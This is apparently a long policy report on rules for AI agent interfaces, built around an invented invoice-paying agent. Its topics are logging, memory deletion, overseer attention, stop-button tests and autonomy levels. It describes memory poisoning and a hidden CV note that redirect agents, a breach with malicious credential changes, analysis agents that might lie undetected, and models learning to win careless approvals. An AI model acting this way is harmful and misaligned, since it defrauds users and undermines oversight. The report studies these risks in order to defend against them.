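Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In the case of the stolen credentials, the analysis agent did not clearly explain that the change was malicious and deceptive.

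The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. It still thinks an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

The accounts agent's logs are simpler, but they also grow quickly. At eight entries per invoice and 400 invoices a day, they reach 400,000 entries in 125 working days, or about six months. An auditor who read one entry every five seconds would need fourteen 40-hour weeks to read them all.

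Sampling helps with some questions. METR's sample of 100 messages was enough to estimate how complete its records were, but a random sample is a poor way to find something rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, an auditor who checks 200 payments at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a single fraud:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

An auditor would do better to search for every payment to an account number that first appeared in an invoice. This search is simple if the log records where each account number came from, and almost impossible if the log contains only a paragraph of the agent's commentary. A logging rule should therefore require firms to make such searches possible, because keeping everything can give an auditor more records without helping her know where to look.

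### What an agent remembers

An agent's memory consists of notes that the scaffold stores after one run and shows to the model in a later one. A note might record the clerk's instruction to send her large payments before noon, or the agent's inference that she usually approves packaging invoices. At the start of the next run, the scaffold searches these notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions.

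A mistake stored in an agent's memory can affect later runs. Suppose the fraudster's invoice led the agent to note that the packaging supplier had moved to the account ending 7731. The clerk stops the run, the bank recovers the money and the company starts a new agent. If that agent reads the old notes, it may pay the fraudster again next month. Nannini and colleagues mention that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has identified poisoning through memory as a threat.

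They also treat accumulated memory as a form of the "adaptiveness after deployment" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. To trace such drift, the log must record which notes the agent read in each run, and in which version. Otherwise an auditor may see the same software handle two identical invoices differently and be unable to tell why.

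Feng and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory because it may contain wrong inferences, or private facts that an attacker could trick the agent into revealing. Their examples of systems that allow this are Cursor, a coding tool, and Gumbo, a research system that uses what is on a person's screen as context. They worry that developers could discourage people from using the feature by burying it in a settings menu, and suggest a rule on the number of clicks needed to reach it. A tester could easily count the clicks, but this wouldn't show whether the delete button works.

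### What it takes to forget something

A memory screen can be accurate only if the software firm keeps memory in a separate store that it can list and edit. If the firm has instead trained the model on the notes, the clerk has no entry to delete, because the facts are in the model's weights. Removing a fact reliably may require retraining.

Each entry should also show its source. "Packaging supplier uses account 7731" looks reasonable by itself, but less so beside "source: invoice_0881.pdf, not confirmed". The screen should separate what someone told the agent from what the agent inferred, because the clerk will correct them differently. She can withdraw an instruction, but if she deletes a wrong inference, the agent may make it again when it sees the same evidence.

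Deletion is the most difficult part. Suppose the agent has noted that the clerk is away on Friday mornings for physiotherapy, and she deletes the note. By then the information may also be in:

- a weekly summary that mentions her "health appointments"
- a search index that holds a numerical version of the note
- the memory of a sub-agent that schedules approvals
- last night's backup

To reach all of these, the scaffold has to record what it made from each note, much as the consent ledger tracked where each file came from. It can then delete the summary or rebuild it from the remaining notes. For the backup, it can keep a list of deleted entry numbers and delete those entries again whenever somebody restores an old copy.

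ChatGPT is an early example of the problem. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a page for viewing and deleting saved memories. In 2025, it also let the assistant draw on past conversations, so a user who wanted it to forget something had to delete both the saved memory and the conversation.

An edit can also do harm, for example if a dishonest employee adds a note that finance has verified account 7731. The log should record who changed each memory entry. Letting users edit memory is also much safer if no note can authorise a payment, so the scaffold should take account numbers from the supplier records instead of from memory.

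### The people in the notes

The GDPR, the European data protection law, already gives people rights over much of this information. Article 15 lets a person obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, Article 16 lets them correct it, and Article 17 lets them have it erased in certain circumstances. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR among the laws that apply to invoice-paying agents, because these agents handle data about employees and vendors.

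These rights belong to the person the data describes, who may never see the agent's interface. Suppose the packaging supplier is a sole trader, and the agent has noted that she "is probably in financial difficulty". She can't open the memory screen the clerk uses, so even a screen that meets Feng and colleagues' proposal doesn't help her unless the company can also search all its agents' memories for her name. If she disputes the inference, the company might delete it or attach her explanation.

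The same rights can extend to logs. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but usually not which employees had. The accounts agent's log also contains data about the clerk, including her three-second approval. Such details could help the auditor understand the fraud, but a manager could use them to rank employees by speed.

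The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

### Keeping records and erasing them

If the clerk deletes the note about her physiotherapy from the agent's memory but the log keeps everything the model read, the company still has a copy. If the company erases that copy too, an investigator may be unable to explain why the agent sent a payment early.

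The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, does not apply where an organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or for legal claims. A sensible interpretation is that the provider of a high-risk system must keep a usable log for six months but should include as little personal data as possible.

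The company that runs the accounts agent probably can't rely on the AI Act's logging duty at all. Accounting law may require it to keep the payment record for years, but that is no reason to keep a note about physiotherapy. It would do better to separate the records by purpose. With invented periods, the arrangement might be:

| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, payee, authority and approval | As long as accounting law requires | Finance staff and auditors |
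| Steps of the run, with entry numbers for any notes used | 12 months | Auditors and the software firm's investigators |
| Text of deleted notes | 6 months, encrypted | Investigators, with two people's permission |
| Time taken to approve each payment | 30 days, then only averages | The team that tests the interface |

In this design, the main log records that the agent read note 19, version 3, but not the note's contents. When the clerk deletes the note, the agent loses access at once, and an encrypted copy goes into a locked store. Six months later, the company destroys the encryption key. The chain of fingerprints stays intact because the company calculated it from the encrypted text, which stays the same. Destroying the key works as erasure only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or the note.

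Personal details can still be recovered after they are replaced with fingerprints. A British account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop could fingerprint them all in minutes and find the match. The company should add a secret key to the calculation and store the key elsewhere. Under the international draft, de-identification means removing the link between identifying details and the person or organisation they describe, and includes preventing indirect identification.

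The locked store would attract thieves because it holds exactly the information that people asked the company to remove. The company could also keep adding reasons to open it. There is still a case for the store, because a clerk who finds the fraudster's account number in the agent's memory will probably delete it right away, and that note is the best evidence of how the fraud was meant to continue.

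The interface should disclose that a locked copy of a deleted note remains. A message reading only "Deleted" would be false for the six months that the copy exists. An accurate message would be "The agent can no longer use this note. Investigators can open a locked copy until 4 March." The firm can display this only if it has built the locked store and set the date on which it destroys the key.

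## Whether human overseers notice what the interface shows

An accurate screen protects the company only if the clerk looks at it and understands it. Most of the experiments on traces and approval prompts tested people in a single session, whereas the clerk will watch the same queue for months, and almost every payment in it will be fine. Decades of research on pilots and plant operators suggest that her attention and skills will decline, though the evidence about AI agents is newer and more limited.

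### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the operator's job becomes watching it and stepping in when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. A more reliable machine gives the operator less practice, and the failures that remain tend to be the difficult ones.

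Automation bias leads the clerk to accept a particular payment because the agent proposed it. She can also lose situation awareness, her sense of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. When she entered every invoice herself, she knew that the packaging supplier had used the same bank for years. After a year of approving the agent's work, she may not know this, so a new account number doesn't look odd to her.

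A more reliable agent can reduce the number of missed mistakes even if the person overseeing it catches a smaller share of them. In an invented example, the agent makes one serious mistake in 8,000 payments. At 400 payments a day, the clerk meets about one a month and catches 80% of them. The software firm then makes the agent ten times more reliable. She now meets a mistake about every ten months and, being out of practice, catches only 20%. The average number of mistakes missed over ten months falls from two to 0.8.

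The company is still better off, even with a much worse overseer. The danger is that the finance manager assumes the clerk is as attentive as before and raises the agent's limit from £5,000 to £500,000.

### Noticing a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or booking a trip. The researchers had sabotaged every agent. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking.

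Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Rate of noticing |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Fewer people could explain what had gone wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert). Li and colleagues give the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set of sizes, the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance.

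The alert seemed to help most where checking was easy. In a web search task, it raised the rate at which people noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50%. In the travel task, where people had to compare whole itineraries, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

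Participants who distrusted the agent during the task noticed more than those who trusted it (23.2% against 7.0%). The distrust may have been a result of noticing something strange rather than the reason they noticed it. Computing professionals did slightly worse than other users, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of the output and take the process for granted. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of an experienced accounts clerk.

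A system can interrupt at the right moment only if it has already identified the output as suspicious. In this study, people mostly failed to notice a problem even when interrupted at that moment. A scaffold that can identify suspicious output could hold the payment until somebody had checked the account, which would protect the company better than an alert.

### Watching an agent use a website

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to watch mode. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip.

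Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. Their figures show an improvement in ten tasks, a tie at 100% in four and a worse result in two. With about eleven people per task in each condition, the comparison for any single task is weak evidence, but the overall direction is clear.

It is less clear how much the people contributed. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Averaging the published rates for each group of tasks gives this:

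| | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven designs that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
| Five designs where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Supervision helped in both groups, but it failed almost half the time in exactly the cases where the agent needed a person's judgement.

People often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The interviews suggest a reason for this small difference. Several participants had looked only at the item the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling. Eight participants also struggled to follow a screen that showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the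 other.

The clerk might likewise check the invoice the agent opened without noticing that the supplier sent a corrected one an hour later. A display that follows the agent's path tends to narrow the overseer's attention in this way. An interface could counter this by showing relevant documents the agent did not open.

More effort from the overseer doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' code kept checking it but missed hidden faults because they ran the wrong tests or misread the results. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success varied a lot. So a regulator can't judge oversight by counting clicks or asking overseers how confident they feel.

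### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a biology laboratory, where the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, explained how he would check an agent that labels a fly's leg movements. The agent must mark each video frame as "stance" when the leg is on the ground or "swing" when it is in the air. It calculates the leg's speed, smooths the result and applies a cutoff.

These labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, because a fly also moves its legs to groom itself. The agent therefore has to match the leg data with a second file that records when the fly was walking. The laboratory's programming languages include Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this difference causes the one-frame shift mentioned earlier.

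Ryo could describe this fault because he knew the method. A better chart would not have helped someone who had never done the analysis to notice it. Unlike the clerk, his team was also testing agents on prepared tasks and could study the records afterwards at its own pace.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four conditions:

- Knowledge: the overseer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
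- Observation: she can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- Control: she can limit its tools, its data and its actions.
- Intervention: she can step in before a small error becomes a large one.

In the systems studied, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. Interface rules could easily have the same bias. A legislator can describe a stop button in a sentence, but the button's usefulness depends on what the clerk knows. A rule could require the software firm to list the agent's common failures on the screen, but it could not make the clerk remember what a normal invoice from the packaging supplier looks like.

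### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Checking an agent's work requires expertise and alertness. People keep their expertise by doing the work, which the agent now does, and they become less alert as they approve one harmless request after another.

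This is a position paper with no new experiments, and the studies it cites vary in how directly they support the claim.

The most worrying measurement comes from a study of Polish endoscopy centres, which compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is direct evidence about a skill patients depend on, but the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same months may have caused the drop. The tool was also a detection aid rather than an agent that the doctors supervised.

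An experiment that recorded brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is much less relevant to the clerk's job, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone got worse at catching mistakes.

The evidence about agents themselves consists mostly of interviews and personal accounts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but interviews at one point in time can't show a decline. The developers also did preventive work, such as setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand. Passi co-wrote this study, the laboratory report and the position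 paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

From this material, Mitchell and colleagues infer a feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves actions without much scrutiny.
2. The developer treats her approvals as evidence that the agent did well, and trains on them.
3. The model learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
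4. Those summaries make scrutiny harder, and the next approvals are worse.

The accounts clerk's three-second approval of a £4,200 payment could become a training example in which paying a new account was the right answer, though nobody at the developer would have intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and nobody has yet observed all of it. There is some evidence for parts of it, since people do approve carelessly and prefer chatbots that agree with them. But a developer can break the loop at the second step by training only on approvals that somebody has checked against what later happened. Whether the loop exists in a given product therefore depends on training practices that companies rarely disclose. A regulator could ask about these practices, but that would regulate training rather than the interface.

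One objection is that people will learn to be careful with agents, as they learned not to believe everything a search engine finds. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The point about speed is persuasive, but people also need feedback to learn to be careful, and overseers get little of it if nobody tells them which of their approvals were mistakes.

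### What happened when Tesla added alerts

The regulation of driver assistance is a precedent because the car steers while the driver supervises. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA was concerned that the controls on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, might not be enough to prevent misuse.

The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from suitable roads, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In practice, the remedy was close to an interface rule, since most of the changes concerned what the driver saw and when the controls worked.

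NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, having identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed too and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. In a letter to Tesla, the agency counted 20 such crashes. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

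Twenty crashes don't show that the update failed, since that would require comparing the crash rate per mile before and after it. But they gave the regulator good reason to doubt that more alerts had solved the problem. It learned of the crashes only because they are conspicuous and carmakers must report many of them, whereas no authority collects reports of bad approvals by accounts clerks.

A rule also shouldn't let users switch off its main protection. If the clerk can permanently dismiss the account-number warning with one click, she probably will on a busy Friday.

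### Who takes the blame

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do. The policies also make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, adding a human reviewer lets a government agency defend an inaccurate algorithm for detecting benefit fraud that it could not otherwise defend, even if the reviewer catches few of the algorithm's mistakes.

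An interface rule could legitimise an agent in the same way. The software firm might advertise that its product has every approval prompt the law requires, and the finance manager might then give the agent access to an account she would otherwise have kept from it.

Green would instead require the agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The agency's case would then go to public review. This process would suit a welfare office better than thousands of private accounts departments, but firms could bear a similar burden of proof. A firm could claim credit for human oversight only if it had measured how many mistakes the humans catch.

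The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest an accident, such as a reviewer, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Fink's "liability sponge" is a similar idea. Passi and Singh apply the moral crumple zone to agents, whose users may be "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

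The log of the fraudulent payment records the clerk's approval but not the finance manager's decision to assign her four hundred payments a day. An interface rule could make the record fairer by requiring the log to include how many requests she had received that day and what the prompt had shown her.

### Keeping the overseer alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which would deliberately slow the overseer down. For example, the screen could hide the agent's account number until the clerk has looked up the supplier's record and typed in the number she expects. She would then compare two numbers instead of glancing at one, and the agent's answer could not influence hers. Experiments with other AI tools support this kind of friction, but users tend to prefer tools without it, so firms have a reason to leave it out.

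Planting errors is a direct way to test whether overseers are paying attention. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The accounts agent could occasionally propose a payment to a wrong account and record whether the clerk refuses it.

Testing an overseer with fake payments requires changes to the software behind the interface. The scaffold must track which payments are fake, keep them from reaching the bank even if the overseer approves them, and label them in the log so that an auditor doesn't mistake them for fraud. The agent's model shouldn't receive this information, because its commentary might reveal which payments are fake.

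If the clerk gets 20 prompts a day and one contains a planted error, the company has 20 results after four working weeks. Someone who catches 60% of errors has less than a 2% chance of catching 17 or more of the 20, so a month is enough to reveal a serious problem. Planting errors probably also improves attention, because people look harder for things they sometimes find. The measured detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors people catch in offices that don't run such tests.

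The clerk could also learn to recognise the planted items, and a manager could use her score to discipline her. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. They would respond to a missed item with a break, a change of task or retraining.

Some older evidence supports staff rotation. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, people monitoring an automated system missed many of its failures. Those who then did the task by hand for ten minutes detected more failures when the automation resumed than those who had only watched. The clerk might pay twenty invoices by hand every Friday, which would also keep her familiar with the suppliers.

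### Deciding before the agent runs

All of these remedies try to keep a person watching while the agent runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the run. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews a monthly summary, she may learn too late that the agent has been dismissing her students.

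Instead, she would write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent would work within these, and she would afterwards inspect what happened and revise them. For the accounts agent, the finance manager might require a person to confirm any new account by telephone. The clerk would then deal with a few cases, knowing that something about them is unusual.

This is the most promising of the replies, because ordinary software can enforce many such limits equally well at any time. But values such as "be kind to students" can't become a simple check, so the model has to interpret them. Somebody must also foresee what could go wrong, and the people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask" and blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk of an illusion of control.

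They also argue that whoever sets the limits should be held responsible for the result, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. In the accounts department, that would be the finance manager rather than the clerk. Their argument is moral and doesn't settle legal liability, but it would shift the blame towards someone who could have prevented the loss.

### What a rule on the interface can't reach

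An interface rule can make the software firm provide tools for alert oversight. The employer decides whether anybody has time to use them.

| Measure | Required of the software firm | Required of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Ask for the clerk's own answer before showing the agent's | Set workloads that leave time for it |
| Planted errors | Build test payments that can't reach the bank | Run the tests and respond to misses |
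| Detection rates | Test the interface with typical users before sale | Measure its own staff under normal conditions |
| Rotation and practice | Let staff take a share of the work by hand | Schedule it and employ enough people |
| Limits set in advance | Enforce them outside the model | Write them, review them and name who is responsible |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act already requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a maximum number of decisions per hour or a minimum amount of manual practice. US aviation law is more specific. It limits how long airline pilots may fly and be on duty, and requires rest between duties, instead of relying on a tired pilot to notice a warning light.

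A comparable duty for people who oversee agents would belong in employment or safety law. The software could support it, for example by locking the approval screen after two hours, but a manager could give the clerk other tiring work during the break. Cost is the harder problem, because many companies buy an agent so they can employ fewer clerks, and these measures require them to keep enough clerks who can still do the job without it.

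## Checking compliance, and agents the rules do not reach

The cookie banner is probably the best-known interface duty. EU privacy law requires websites to get consent before storing advertising cookies on a user's device, and the GDPR raised the standard of consent in 2018. Many sites put up a banner but kept tracking people who had never agreed. Researchers and regulators have since learned how to catch these sites, and much of that applies to agents.

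### Banners that offered no real choice

Many websites get their banner from a consent platform, a company that supplies ready-made ones. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, wrote a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and read the banners supplied by five leading platforms. It captured 680 of them, which the researchers compared with three minimum conditions drawn from European law:

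- Visitors consent by doing something, such as clicking a button. On 32.5% of the sites, scrolling, closing the banner or merely visiting could count as consent.
- Refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything. Only 12.6% of the sites offered this, and half had no "reject all" button.
- No optional box is ticked in advance. On 56.2% of the sites, at least one was.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. The true rate of compliance was probably lower, because the law has other requirements that a program can't easily check. The program also read only what the banner displayed, so it couldn't detect whether clicking "reject" stopped the tracking.

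The researchers then tested how much banner design affected consent. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent banners to the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of interactions never went past the first. Most participants were young and university-educated, and few were used to European banners, so the effect may differ in other groups.

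The French regulator, the CNIL, found a different fault on the clothing company Shein's website. The banner had a button for refusing all cookies, but when visitors clicked it, the site placed new cookies and kept reading old ones. The CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) reports that the regulator fined Shein €150 million for this and other breaches, two years after inspecting the site. Its *Cookie regulation* (2025) reports a €325 million fine for Google. Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025) adds that Google's companies had six months to obtain valid consent, after which each would owe €100,000 per day of delay.

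British enforcement relied more on letters than on fines. By January 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had checked the 200 most popular websites and raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025). By December, 979 of the top 1,000 had passed its checks, 415 without any intervention and 564 after the regulator contacted them (ICO, 2025). The ICO issued only 17 preliminary enforcement notices. It also got consent platforms to make their default designs compliant, as Nouwens and colleagues had recommended in 2020.

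This success may not last. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* describes a later check of 200 sites by a commercial agency, which reported widespread breaches. The results may instead differ because the agency applied different criteria.

The ICO could check a thousand websites because any visitor's browser can record which cookies a site places. A stop button on an accounts agent is harder to check because the tester needs a customer account, a payment run and a bank that will accept fake payments. A law that requires a working stop button should therefore also require the software firm to provide a test environment.

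### A test for a stop button

Some of the banners had no button for refusing, some had a button that did nothing, and some put the button where few people would find it. An agent's interface can fail in the same ways, so a tester should check first that the feature is present, then that it works under load and in the middle of a task, and finally that overseers who use it detect planted errors.

The test for the accounts agent's stop button might look like this. The thresholds are invented, and the tester uses a copy of the product connected to a dummy bank.

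| Level | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Opens every screen that shows a running agent, including the phone app | The button is visible on each screen and takes one click |
| Function | Runs the agent and its sub-agents at twice the normal workload and presses stop 300 times, at every stage from reading an invoice to updating the books | No payment request reaches the bank more than two seconds after a press, and the books show correctly what was paid or is still uncertain |
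| Use | Has 60 accounts clerks each supervise two hours of ordinary payments; at a random moment in the second hour, the agent starts paying a fraudster's account | At least 49 clerks stop the agent before the third wrong payment |

The product passes only if it meets all three criteria.

The numbers limit how often a bad product can pass by luck. If the button failed once in every 100 presses, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be about 5%:

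0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Similarly, if the interface let only 70% of clerks stop the agent in time, 49 or more of the 60 would do so about 3% of the time. An interface that worked for 90% of clerks would almost always pass.

Many current products would probably fail the third level. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A regulator could first require firms to publish their results, then set a pass mark once it knows what a good product can achieve.

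A firm might also pass by making the scaffold halt the agent whenever it tries to pay an unfamiliar account, leaving the clerk with nothing to stop. The tester should count this as a pass, since the company's money is safe. The interface test would then have led to a better safeguard.

A test result applies to one version of the software, and firms may update an agent every week. The first two levels are easy to repeat because a program can press the button, so a firm could run them before every release. It could repeat the test with clerks once a year, or whenever it changes the screen substantially.

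### Who should run it

Feng and colleagues suggest that policymakers work with national AI safety institutes, such as those in the US and the UK, and with outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations already test AI systems with developers before release. Testing whether a stop button works on an agent that might interfere with its own scaffold takes unusual expertise, and these organisations would be well suited to doing it.

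Evaluators would struggle with the number of products. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents in their index, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. The accounts agent comes from a software firm that safety institutes have no particular reason to test. Evaluators also often depend on the developer for access. OpenAI, for example, selected the first transcripts of the Hugging Face breach that METR received. An evaluator that a company can turn away is in a weaker position than the ICO, which had the power to impose fines when it sent its letters.

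The test with clerks needs yet another set of skills. It resembles the usability tests that manufacturers run on medical devices, and a specialist in dangerous AI capabilities may never have run a test of that kind.

The institutes would probably be more useful if they wrote the test methods. Software firms or accredited laboratories could run the tests, and a regulator with legal powers could repeat a sample of them. The regulator could also follow the ICO and start with the platforms where businesses build their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that one of these, HubSpot Breeze, requires approval for actions by default, but lets agents with automatic triggers run in the background without approval. Changing one default on such a platform could affect thousands of agents.

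### What outsiders can learn from documents

Without access to a test environment, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues read documentation for their 30 agents up to the end of 2025. They also opened accounts or tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer tools that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files | 3 |
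| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| Watch mode | 5 |
| Detailed action trace with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed trace | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop | 4 |

These figures concern only the first level of the test, and are incomplete even there. The stop controls documented for 20 agents may work badly, and the four agents without a documented one may have a control that their developers never described. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

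The documentation can still reveal bad designs. On some business platforms, a customer can stop an agent only by stopping all of its agents at once or by withdrawing that agent from service. A clerk who wants to stop one payment run may hesitate to press a button that also shuts down customer support.

Companies and researchers also describe what agents do in more detail than how to correct them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described traces of an agent's actions, but only six made clear where a person or policy could intervene, and only two explained recovery. The sample favoured detailed documents, so ordinary product pages may reveal even less. Shi and DiFranzo worry that showing users a record can replace accountability, because it leaves users to check actions they can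 no longer prevent.

A regulator that relies on documents needs a way to distinguish claims from demonstrations. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that rates a released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether the agent controls consequential actions. Each capability gets a score from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing. The scores and a set of minimum requirements determine how many stripes the agent gets, from zero to seven. An agent can earn two stripes with documents and code, but a third requires evidence from actual runs.

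Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation. By design, none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen repositories earned one stripe, and one repository earned two. The other 12 got no definite level because the language models that judged them had not seen the necessary files.

When the models judged the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. A firm could therefore improve its rating by choosing which files the models see. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing early results and have not yet validated the levels, so a regulator shouldn't adopt the scale. The separate grade for evidence is worth copying, though, because it could show that nobody has tried the software firm's stop button even if the firm gets full marks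 for describing it.

### When the user can only watch

Every test so far assumes that somebody has a control to use. Feng, who led the interface proposal, has also written about how much control different agents leave to their users. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | The accounts agent at this level |
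|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the payments and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share the invoices, and she can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for her advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and she can only read the logs or switch it off |

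The paper treats an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every payment, or let a simple one run all night unsupervised. The accounts agent, which asks for approval of payments over £1,000, is mostly at level 4.

Most of the interface rules have nothing to regulate at level 5, because the clerk gets no approval prompts and can't take over or change the agent's course. A law that requires approval for large payments therefore prohibits level 5 for that task. Without such a requirement, the law can regulate only the logs and the off-switch.

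The off-switch is useful only if the clerk knows when to press it. She has no reason to open the log unprompted, so she needs alerts, and the scaffold needs a monitor to trigger them. Regulating an observer's interface therefore largely means regulating the monitor behind it.

Some products already leave users close to this position. Staufer and colleagues put browser agents at levels 4 and 5. They found that two of the five agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little or no way to intervene once a task had started.

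Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer that added a tool would have to renew the certificate. To determine the level, evaluators would first run the agent without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent completed enough of its tasks.

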